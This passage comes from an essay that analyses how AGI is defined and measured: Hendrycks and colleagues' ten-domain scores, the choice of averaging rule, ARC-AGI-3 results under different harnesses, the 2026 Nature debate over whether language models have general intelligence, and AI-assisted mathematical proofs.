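| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
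| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, partly because the researchers gave it no credit for handling images or sound. GPT-5 scored zero only in long-term memory storage. A model's internal numbers don't change while people use it, so it keeps nothing from earlier conversations unless software gives it the text again. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia. The table doesn't show some other weaknesses. GPT-5's 4 points for memory retrieval all came from producing ideas quickly, and it got none of the 4 points available for not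 making things up.

The scores are rough because Hendrycks and colleagues provide task descriptions and examples rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to reach different totals. Their table of scores includes no human results. A score of 100 percent represents someone highly proficient in everything tested, from calculus to musical judgment, and many well-educated adults would fall short of that. So GPT-5's score of 57 percent does not mean that it has 57 percent of an ordinary adult's abilities.

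Newer models don't seem to have official scores. In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and in November *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still used the 2025 figures. Better reasoning alone would raise GPT-5's total by at most 3 points, to 60, because the model already had 7 of the 10 points for on-the-spot reasoning.

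The total also depends on which abilities the researchers left out. They started from a list of 16 broad human abilities and dropped six physical and sensory ones, such as touch and smell. If those six counted as much as the other ten and GPT-5 scored zero on each, its average would fall from 57 to 36 percent. Older ideas of AGI included physical tasks. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", in which a machine must enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell says in the same article that definitions of AGI lost their connection to the physical world once it was obvious that machines would remain bad at handling objects.

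A LessWrong post, *a bad definition of agi*, complains that GPT-5 lacks something most people have but nobody can define. Its example is a hairdresser who cuts your hair exactly as you asked and then tells you it looks awful. The post may be right, but an ability that nobody can define is hard to add to the ten-domain score.

### When one domain is weak

Suppose a model scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean, the ordinary average that Hendrycks and colleagues use, is 82. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is 72. Its harmonic mean, ten divided by the sum of 1/score over the domains, is 50. Its minimum is 10.

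The rules also differ in which improvements they reward.

| Rule | Original score | Weak domain rises from 10 to 20 | One strong domain rises from 90 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 82 | 83 | 83 |
| Geometric mean | 72 | 77 | 73 |
| Harmonic mean | 50 | 67 | 50 |
| Minimum | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another. He starts from a formula that covers all four rules. For *n* scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, it is

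*M*(*p*) = ((*s*₁^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

This gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches zero, and the minimum as *p* falls toward minus infinity. Fourati thinks the strict rules are too punitive and the arithmetic mean too generous, so he averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. On this measure GPT-4's score falls from 27 to 7 percent and GPT-5's from 58 to 24 percent (his starting score for GPT-5 is one point higher than the one in the table above).

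The figure of 24 depends heavily on how Fourati treats zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero too. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of a perfect score, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. Using one hundredth instead would raise the geometric mean to about 39 and his overall measure from 24 to about 36, even though no memory test is precise enough to distinguish between the two replacement values.

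He also notes that versions of GPT-5 scored 10 and 18 percent on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2, which is closer to 24 percent than to 58. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so a later model that solved 95 percent of those puzzles would not be 95 percent of the way to AGI.

A better argument for penalizing weak domains is that many tasks need several abilities at once. If each task needed only one ability, a model that scored 90 in nine domains and 10 in the other would succeed on 82 percent of tasks spread evenly over the domains. If each task needed all ten, and the chances of success were independent, it would succeed on only 3.9 percent (0.9^9 × 0.1). A model that scored 82 in every domain would have the same arithmetic mean but succeed on 13.7 percent of those tasks, more than three times as many. Real work falls between these extremes.

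Scoring generality by the weakest domain would underrate people with a severe deficit in one faculty. Someone born deaf might score zero in auditory processing and do well in every other domain, but their overall score would be zero, the same as that of a system that failed in every domain. Deaf people can read, write and sign, so not hearing keeps them from far fewer tasks than a zero suggests.

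Memory is a harder case. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy, and afterward Molaison could form almost no lasting memories of new facts or events. Two years later he scored 112 on an IQ test, where the average is 100. He could hold a conversation and do crosswords, but he needed other people's care for the rest of his life. Hendrycks and colleagues warn about an AI with a very similar profile, which scores 90 percent overall but zero for memory storage. Because the arithmetic mean matches Molaison's IQ better but the strict rules match his inability to live alone, I would look at the ten scores separately before combining them, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

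The choice of mean affects how far away AGI seems but not the threshold for reaching it, because each of these means reaches 100 only when all ten domains do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly treats the definition as requiring parity with people in every domain. Neither Molaison nor the deaf mathematician would meet that standard. A score below 100 percent therefore can't show that a system lacks general intelligence, unless we are willing to say that they lack it too.

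### Measuring how quickly a system learns

A five-year-old would also do badly on the ten domains, since many of them test what someone has already learned. But a five-year-old can pick up a new game in minutes. The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that young children learn quickly and flexibly but plan poorly for the long term, which is one reason she doubts that general intelligence exists.

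In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Even a poor learner can become good at a particular task with enough practice. In Sutskever's comparison, a student who does well in programming contests after 100 hours of practice is a better learner than one who practiced for 10,000, although contest results alone would not show this. On Chollet's view, a system is an AGI if it can learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

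Chollet also designed the first test in a series called ARC-AGI. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) explains that each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and that an unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The test-taker has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as counting, symmetry and the persistence of objects.

The third version, which the ARC Prize Foundation introduced in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), replaces the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nobody tells the player that, or how to win. The player has to explore, work out the rules, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They published 25 games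 as a demonstration and kept 110 others private. They made the private games harder and unlike the public ones, so that practice on the public games would help less.

A model's score on a level is (*h*/*a*)², up to a cap, where *h* is the human baseline number of actions and *a* is the number the model takes. A model scores 25 percent if it takes twice as many actions as the baseline, and 1 percent if it takes ten times as many. Later levels count more than earlier ones.

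In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4, GPT-5.4 0.2 and Grok-4.20 0.1. Even with the squaring, finishing the games slowly can't by itself explain scores this low. The testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes is worth at least about 4 percent. Opus therefore completed at most about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

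The foundation reports that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. For many games, six or more did. The human baseline for a level comes only from people who completed it, so a typical person playing all the games would score well below 100 percent. The tests do not support the claim, made in the press, that an average person can solve every game.

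### From under 1 percent to 100

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two results for the model, which OpenAI released in September. Each result comes from a different harness, the software that controls what the model sees and remembers. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from earlier moves, and the software condenses long histories. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports similar gaps between harnesses for other companies' models.

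| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |

(Early reports in November put Fable 5.2 at 79 percent on the standard harness.)

The adapted harness seems closer to the conditions people had, because a human player remembers why they made the last move without writing it down. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes, and that a single interface allows a fair comparison between companies. Both harnesses are useful, but the standard one also tests note-taking. GPT-6 Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent on the standard harness, depending on the effort level, while on the adapted harness it scored 96.7 percent even at the lowest setting.

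Some of the earlier failures were due to the test conditions. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. With both settings on, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

But the harness cannot explain most of the change. Sol's official score was 7.8 percent, and tripling that gives only about 23 percent. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, the fair comparison between the two OpenAI models is 7.8 percent with 62.7 percent, both on the standard harness. That is still a very large improvement for two months.

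GPT-6 Astra was also efficient by the test's standard. On the adapted harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games.

The score counts only actions inside the game. It doesn't account for cost or for how much the model had practiced before the test. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while human players received roughly $13 per game plus a bonus.

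### Did the models learn to learn?

The March scores were accurate for the models tested then. But newer models, including GPT-6, scored higher within six months, so GPT-5.4's 0.2 percent did not reflect a lasting limit on language models. It is unclear whether the newer models got better at learning unfamiliar tasks in general, or whether their training had begun to include tasks much like these games.

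There is good evidence for a real improvement. The models had not seen the private games, and the results come from three companies. GPT-6 Astra kept notes on objects, positions and rules that read like a working theory of each game, in a compact shorthand such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model impressive and thinks its explicit models of the games vindicate ideas he has long defended. He adds that nobody knows how robust the ability is and expects many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

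The other explanation is also plausible, because something like it probably happened to the earlier tests. A company can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers with a program, and train on the solutions that work. After millions of repetitions, there would be few kinds of puzzle the model had not practiced. *ARC-AGI-3* gives the example of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which, while solving a puzzle, wrote that 3 meant green and 6 meant magenta. ARC-AGI uses those codes, but the prompt had not mentioned them or named the test.

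A high score on the older puzzles doesn't require broad ability, either. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) scored 35.7 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. The model is tiny by current standards and was trained from scratch. Its score was about twice GPT-5 Pro's, though the two models may not have been tested on the same puzzles.

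Success on ARC-AGI-2 also has not reliably predicted success on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 83.9 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7 percent and 2.6 percent. Some of that difference may come from the harness, but it looks like jaggedness between two tests with the same designer and purpose.

GPT-6 Astra's efficiency fits both explanations. A player who needs half as many moves as other people in an unfamiliar game might be an unusually good learner, or might have played thousands of similar games. To tell which, we would need to know how much the player had practiced, as Chollet's definition requires. Human players bring experience too, since many of them grew up with video games.

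Results on other tasks are mixed. TNW reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on a broad index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced. The new model made up facts less often and did better at long knowledge work, but did worse at some other tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in the same month that Hong found it never met Epoch's standard for employees. We would expect a general gain in learning to help with unfamiliar office work, but Epoch's tasks also need taste and judgment, which a fast learner could still lack.

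People can build software around a model, called a harness, that raises its score without making the model any better at learning. In an early experiment, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a harness they had developed on a few other games. Its score rose from zero to 97.1 percent on one game but stayed at zero on another. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on an open model that reached 75.6 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard. The agent tests ideas about a game with short bursts of actions and saves confirmed rules and rejected ideas in files. These files substitute for long-term memory, and they worked well enough for a nine-hour run. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices, none of them decisive.

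The two explanations partly overlap. Practice on many invented games might teach a model how to explore and test hypotheses, which would be a real improvement if the skill carried over to other tasks. To measure how far it carries over, researchers could train one copy of an open model on invented games, leave another copy alone, and then have both learn something that isn't a game, such as an unfamiliar programming language from a short manual. If the trained copy improved only at games, its higher score would be a sign of practice. Companies could also disclose how many invented games they used in training.

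A test that is easier to run would keep the rules of the private games but change how they look, for instance by describing each position in words. Malek and colleagues' puzzles about chameleons and football fans used the same idea. The change should lower a model's score a lot if the model had learned what ARC games usually look like, but only a little if it had learned to explore.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, aimed at tasks that require inventing new ideas. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so replacing its tests as models master them is consistent with its earlier position, though it may look like the retreat that critics accuse skeptics of. Models released before ARC-AGI-4 cannot have trained on its tasks, so their first scores will be more informative than those of models released months later. A low score would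 still be ambiguous, because the models might have learned to explore but still be unable to invent. New games that require the same exploration in a different format would better show what changed between March and November.

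## The 2026 dispute in Nature over general intelligence

A few months after Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 percent on their AGI scale, four researchers at the University of California San Diego argued in *Nature* that language models had already reached general intelligence. They were the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, and the linguist Leon Bergen. Their paper, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), reports no new experiment. They argue that the existing evidence is sufficient if we ask no more of machines than we do of people.

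### The argument in steps

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. General intelligence means having enough breadth and depth of mental ability. Breadth is ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. Depth is strong performance within them. No exact line marks what is enough, but there are clear cases: people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not.
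3. No person knows everything or can do every mental task, so general intelligence cannot require perfection or universal ability. It does not require a humanlike mind either, since an alien could have it.
4. We judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. We should judge machines in the same way.
5. Language models hold conversations, perform at gold-medal level in mathematics olympiads and solve PhD-level problems in several fields.
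6. General intelligence is the best explanation of this behavior, so the models have it.

The last step is an inference to the best explanation, like concluding from wet streets that it has rained.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The lowest is named after the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a text conversation. In March 2025, judges in one such test picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the actual humans. The middle level is expert performance, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think the leading models have reached the first two levels, and they do not require the third for general intelligence because few people reach it.

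They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. That is true, but a few minutes of conversation are usually enough for us to do so because we already know that people's abilities tend to correlate.

Chen and colleagues also say that no single test is decisive and that the evidence accumulates. How fast it accumulates depends on whether the tests are independent. Suppose a system with general intelligence is five times as likely to pass an exam as a system without it. Three independent passes would favor general intelligence by 125 to 1 (5³). If one shortcut, such as recalling text, is enough to pass all three exams, the second and third passes add little evidence, and the ratio stays close to 5 to 1.

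### Objections they anticipated

One common objection is that models do not set their own goals. Chen and colleagues accept this but deny that it matters. They compare a model to the Oracle of Delphi, which gave answers only when someone asked. Another objection is that models need far more examples than children do. They reply that a chess master who took ten years to learn the game plays as well as one who took a year. That is reasonable as a claim about skill at chess, but Chollet defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and the two players differ on that definition.

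Their reply about bodies is weaker. They start from the common idea that a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They call the objection that intelligence needs a body an anthropocentric bias, one that takes humans as the measure of everything. They say we would still recognize intelligence in a disembodied alien that contacted us by radio. Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, finds this puzzling because their own starting definition takes humans as the measure. If controlling a body counts as a cognitive task, the alien might be intelligent without being generally intelligent in their sense. The wording about breadth and depth avoids this problem, but then we need to know how much a system may lack and still count as generally intelligent.

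Chen and colleagues also accuse skeptics of naming another task that models supposedly cannot do whenever models succeed at one. The charge is fair against someone who said that a task required general intelligence and changed their mind once a model had done it, but not against someone who never accepted that doing the task was enough to show general intelligence.

### The published response

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus responded in Nature with a letter, *Statistical approximation is not general intelligence* (2026). In a longer version, *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse success on particular tasks with general intelligence.

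They say that benchmarks test narrow skills under controlled conditions and that companies can train models on the benchmarks or on similar questions. They cite the chatbot Eugene Goostman to show how easily a test can be gamed, since it reportedly passed the Turing test by exploiting superficial cues and gullible judges. The 73 percent result raises the same doubt, because a system that seems more human than humans must be benefiting from something other than its similarity to them.

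They also cite a study of medical benchmarks in which models stayed accurate when key information was missing but became unstable after small changes to the questions. If a model can correctly answer a question about a scan without being given the scan, its answer is poor evidence that it can read scans.

Their economic evidence is less relevant. They cite an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. But productivity depends on how companies use a system as well as on what it can do, just as a brilliant person adds nothing to productivity if nobody hires them.

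Quattrociocchi and colleagues also object to step 6 because very different processes can produce the same behavior. In 1964, psychologists trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people from photographs without them, and the pigeons could then sort pictures they had never seen. This does not show that pigeons can reason flexibly about people.

In a more recent study that Quattrociocchi worked on, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their ratings often matched, but when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings anyway.

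Both examples show that we can infer too much from one kind of behavior. They are not good arguments against inferring intelligence from behavior in general, because the researchers found the difference between people and models by looking at more behavior, in this case how each responded to weak evidence. We would test the limits of a pigeon's ability in the same way. Chen and colleagues could accept this and say that models need a wider range of tests.

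### Does it matter how the system was made?

The philosopher Tim Maudlin thinks that no amount of good output would be enough by itself to show intelligence. In a comment at Daily Nous, he imagines a look-up table that lists a suitable reply to everything anyone could type. The table would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent.

Such a table could not exist. With an alphabet of 30 symbols, there are 30^1000 possible messages of 1,000 characters, or about 10^1477, and the observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms. Maudlin knows this but says it is beside the point, because he is asking what intelligence is. He is right that good output and intelligence are different things, but step 6 requires only that output be evidence of intelligence, and an impossible table is not a serious rival explanation for anything we observe. Maudlin adds that language models show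 an unintelligent system can be much smaller than the table, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

Maudlin's other, stronger point is that we infer intelligence from everything we know, including where the behavior came from. A person's good answers are weaker evidence of intelligence if they had a phone in their hand. Similarly, we can usually recognize real fruit at a glance, but we should stop relying on a glance if we learn that many people have been making convincing fakes. Chen and colleagues treat it as bias to ask more of a machine than of a person who gives the same answers. Maudlin replies that we should ask more of the machine when we know that the person grew up and went to school and the machine did not.

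This affects how much each test can show, but tests are still useful because researchers can ask about things that were not in a model's training data. For example, they have tested GPT-4 on programming problems published after its cutoff date.

Knowing how a model learned can also help us find its failures. Brian Leiter writes on his blog, Leiter Reports, that law professors have found that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He attributes this to judges leaving some of their real reasons, such as their political preferences, out of the written opinions that models learn from. Another participant replied that this would be ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Either way, a bar exam would not reveal the problem, because it rewards the reasoning that judges write down.

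Alfredo Vannacci goes further than Maudlin in his letter to Nature, *AI and the human mind* (2026). He argues that we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation of what they do. He says we do have one for language models, since we know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. To establish general intelligence, someone would have to show that this mechanism cannot fully account for a model's behavior.

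Vannacci's test is too strict. If neuroscientists one day fully explained a person's behavior in terms of brain cells, that person would fail the test without becoming any less intelligent. Token prediction is also a very incomplete explanation. It covers what a model produces at each step, but not why one model finds a proof that another misses. In Johnson's article, Bergen says that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems.

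In *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio argues that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. If engineers train a model to sound thoughtful, sounding thoughtful is weak evidence that it thinks. He makes an exception for code. Because code either runs or does not, a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. The same exception should cover mathematical proofs.

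### Mistakes of a different kind

Critics often cite hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as facts. Chen and colleagues reply that hallucinations are becoming less common and that people also suffer from false memories and cognitive biases, "often asserting them confidently". They think errors should not rule out intelligence in a model, since they do not rule it out in people.

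This is a good answer to the objection that models make too many mistakes, but it does not address Elisa Freschi's complaint at Daily Nous that models make completely different mistakes from people. Another reader there says that a philosophy professor could tell you roughly which of their own answers might be unreliable, while a model's errors are unpredictable.

Chen and colleagues have part of a reply in step 3. If general intelligence need not be humanlike, then a mistake does not count against it merely for being unfamiliar. We would expect an alien to make some mistakes that no person would. A particular kind of mistake counts against general intelligence only if it shows that an important ability is missing.

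The ability to notice when one might be wrong is a good candidate, because it lets a person stop, check or ask for help. The news study suggests that the models it tested had less of this ability than people, and some of the latest models had become worse at spotting their own failures on one of Rabanser and colleagues' two benchmarks. But people can lack this ability too, as their answers to Kelly and colleagues' question about an invented event showed.

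To show that models are worse than people, researchers would have to give both the same questions, ask how confident they are in each answer, and compare their confidence with accuracy. Until someone does this across many kinds of task, the complaint does not refute Chen and colleagues, though replying that "nobody is perfect" is not enough to answer it.

### Is reliability part of general intelligence?

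Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that general intelligence has always included robustness and reliable generalization to unfamiliar situations. They think some recent accounts weakened the term by leaving these out. For the original meaning, they cite a definition that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007, which measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

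Υ = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*)

The sum covers every environment *μ* that a computer could simulate. *V*(*μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

This formula favors breadth, since a specialist earns rewards in few environments, but it does not reward consistency for its own sake. An agent that earns the full reward half the time and nothing otherwise has a *V* of 0.5, the same as an agent that always earns half the reward. The formula therefore supports what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say about unfamiliar situations better than what they say about consistency. It also has no threshold, so it can be used to rank two systems but not to determine whether either has general intelligence.

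A strict requirement of reliability would exclude many people. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite sensitivity to the wording of a prompt as a weakness of current models, but people are sensitive to wording too. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When the safer program was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when it was described as letting 400 die.

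They also say that models lack persistent goals and struggle with long tasks. Someone with Henry Molaison's amnesia could hardly carry out a plan over several days, but we would not normally say that such a person lacks general intelligence.

The opposite view is that a system can be general and unreliable at the same time. The earlier Noema essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compares language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognized as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was already general, although later computers were far faster and more reliable.

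The comparison with computers has limits, because generality has an exact meaning for computers. A universal machine can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Kenny Easwaran, commenting at Daily Nous, doubts that Turing would have applied this idea to intelligence. No one has similarly proved that a system that can do many mental tasks can do the rest.

Any ability requires some reliability. We would not call someone a good darts player for hitting the bullseye once in a thousand throws. General intelligence must therefore include a reasonable rate of success on unfamiliar tasks. For "human-level" to mean anything, that rate should be set by measuring ordinary people, not by how well we would like a machine to perform. Quattrociocchi and colleagues give no such figure, and Chen and colleagues do not say how unreliable a system could be before it no longer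 counted as generally intelligent.

### Facts or a word?

Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions. Mollick, for example, defines AGI as an AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people can do with a computer.

| Whose definition | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Models had it by February 2026 |
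| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Robustness, reliability on unfamiliar tasks, and pursuit of the system's own goals | Models did not have it |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Matching a well-educated adult in ten domains | 57 percent for GPT-5 |
| Mollick | Matching most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer | "Almost", for Claude Fable 5.2 |

All four verdicts could be correct at once. The blog post *Turing cycles* describes human-level intelligence as a tangle of related abilities, so the answer to the question in Nature may be yes in one sense and no in another. The disagreement over whether a system needs its own goals to count as generally intelligent is mostly about what the term means, because both sides agree that language models do not form goals independently.

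The word can still affect what people do. Salvaggio worries that it leads them to assume a model is generally capable instead of asking whether the model suits a particular task.

Other parts of the dispute are about facts and would remain even if everyone stopped using the term "general intelligence". These include how well models cope with changed conditions, whether they can detect when they might be wrong, and whether they can solve problems that need new ideas. The evidence on the last question has changed the most since February.

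### After the proofs of late 2026

By early 2026, models had solved a few of the many problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted these results as fast searching and recombination of existing techniques. They added that some of the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than deep.

This assessment was reasonable at the time. According to a research paper on AI solutions to Erdős problems, quoted at Leiter Reports, the right expert could easily have solved the problems. Four earlier AI solutions announced as new were already in the literature. The answer to another problem followed from an offhand remark in a 1981 article whose authors seemed not to have noticed the connection.

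Another participant in the same discussion went further, saying that models can interpolate between known examples but cannot extrapolate beyond them, and that there was no reason to expect original proofs. Later proofs contradict him. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede list several, from the disproof in May of an Erdős conjecture that had been open for 80 years to the Riemann hypothesis in November, which had not stayed open for lack of attention from mathematicians.

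The claim about recombination is harder to settle. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson, a computer scientist, refers to "clever new ideas" in the 372 papers that OpenAI released in October. But he writes as if mathematicians had yet to understand those ideas, so his remark is more an expectation than a finding. The Riemann proof is 250,000 pages long, and De Toffoli and Duede complain that such proofs give people no insight. A proof can be correct without anyone knowing whether it contains a new method. Still, if recombining known techniques is enough to prove the Riemann hypothesis, recombination is much more powerful than the response in Nature implied.

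In October, Marcus wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (2026) that OpenAI's system might be a real step toward AGI or might have no generality outside mathematics, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell. In November, he called the second result "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026), but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. His two main reasons were that Alpöge had guided Claude for months and that the work relied on the proof checker Lean and its library of more than two million lines of mathematics, which have no equivalent in medicine or business.

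The need for guidance is a weak reason, since mathematicians often need collaborators and we do not doubt their general intelligence. The dependence on a proof checker is a better reason, because it suggests there will be less progress where nobody can check answers automatically. Marcus says he predicted this pattern in 2024, so he is not simply retreating, as Chen and colleagues would say he is, although he no longer relies on the argument that the problems were obscure. His comparison with Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, is less convincing, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude can do many other things.

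The proofs support Chen and colleagues' case for depth. They arguably reach the third level, which the argument did not require, but they add little evidence of breadth, which was always the less certain part of the case. Chen has also presented the argument in a public lecture for the Osher Lifelong Learning Institute, *The Case for Artificial General Intelligence*. The lecture's summary reaches the same conclusion by the same reasoning and attributes the disagreement partly to emotional and commercial motives.

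We have to judge the complaint about inconsistency separately, because a proof doesn't show how many attempts failed. The evidence on consistency since February is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra was probably at least as reliable as a person on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, but the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested could still fail when someone reworded their instructions. Marcus also pointed out in October that OpenAI had not disclosed how often its system failed. A list of the problems that system tried and failed to solve would show how reliable it is at mathematics, though not at anything else.
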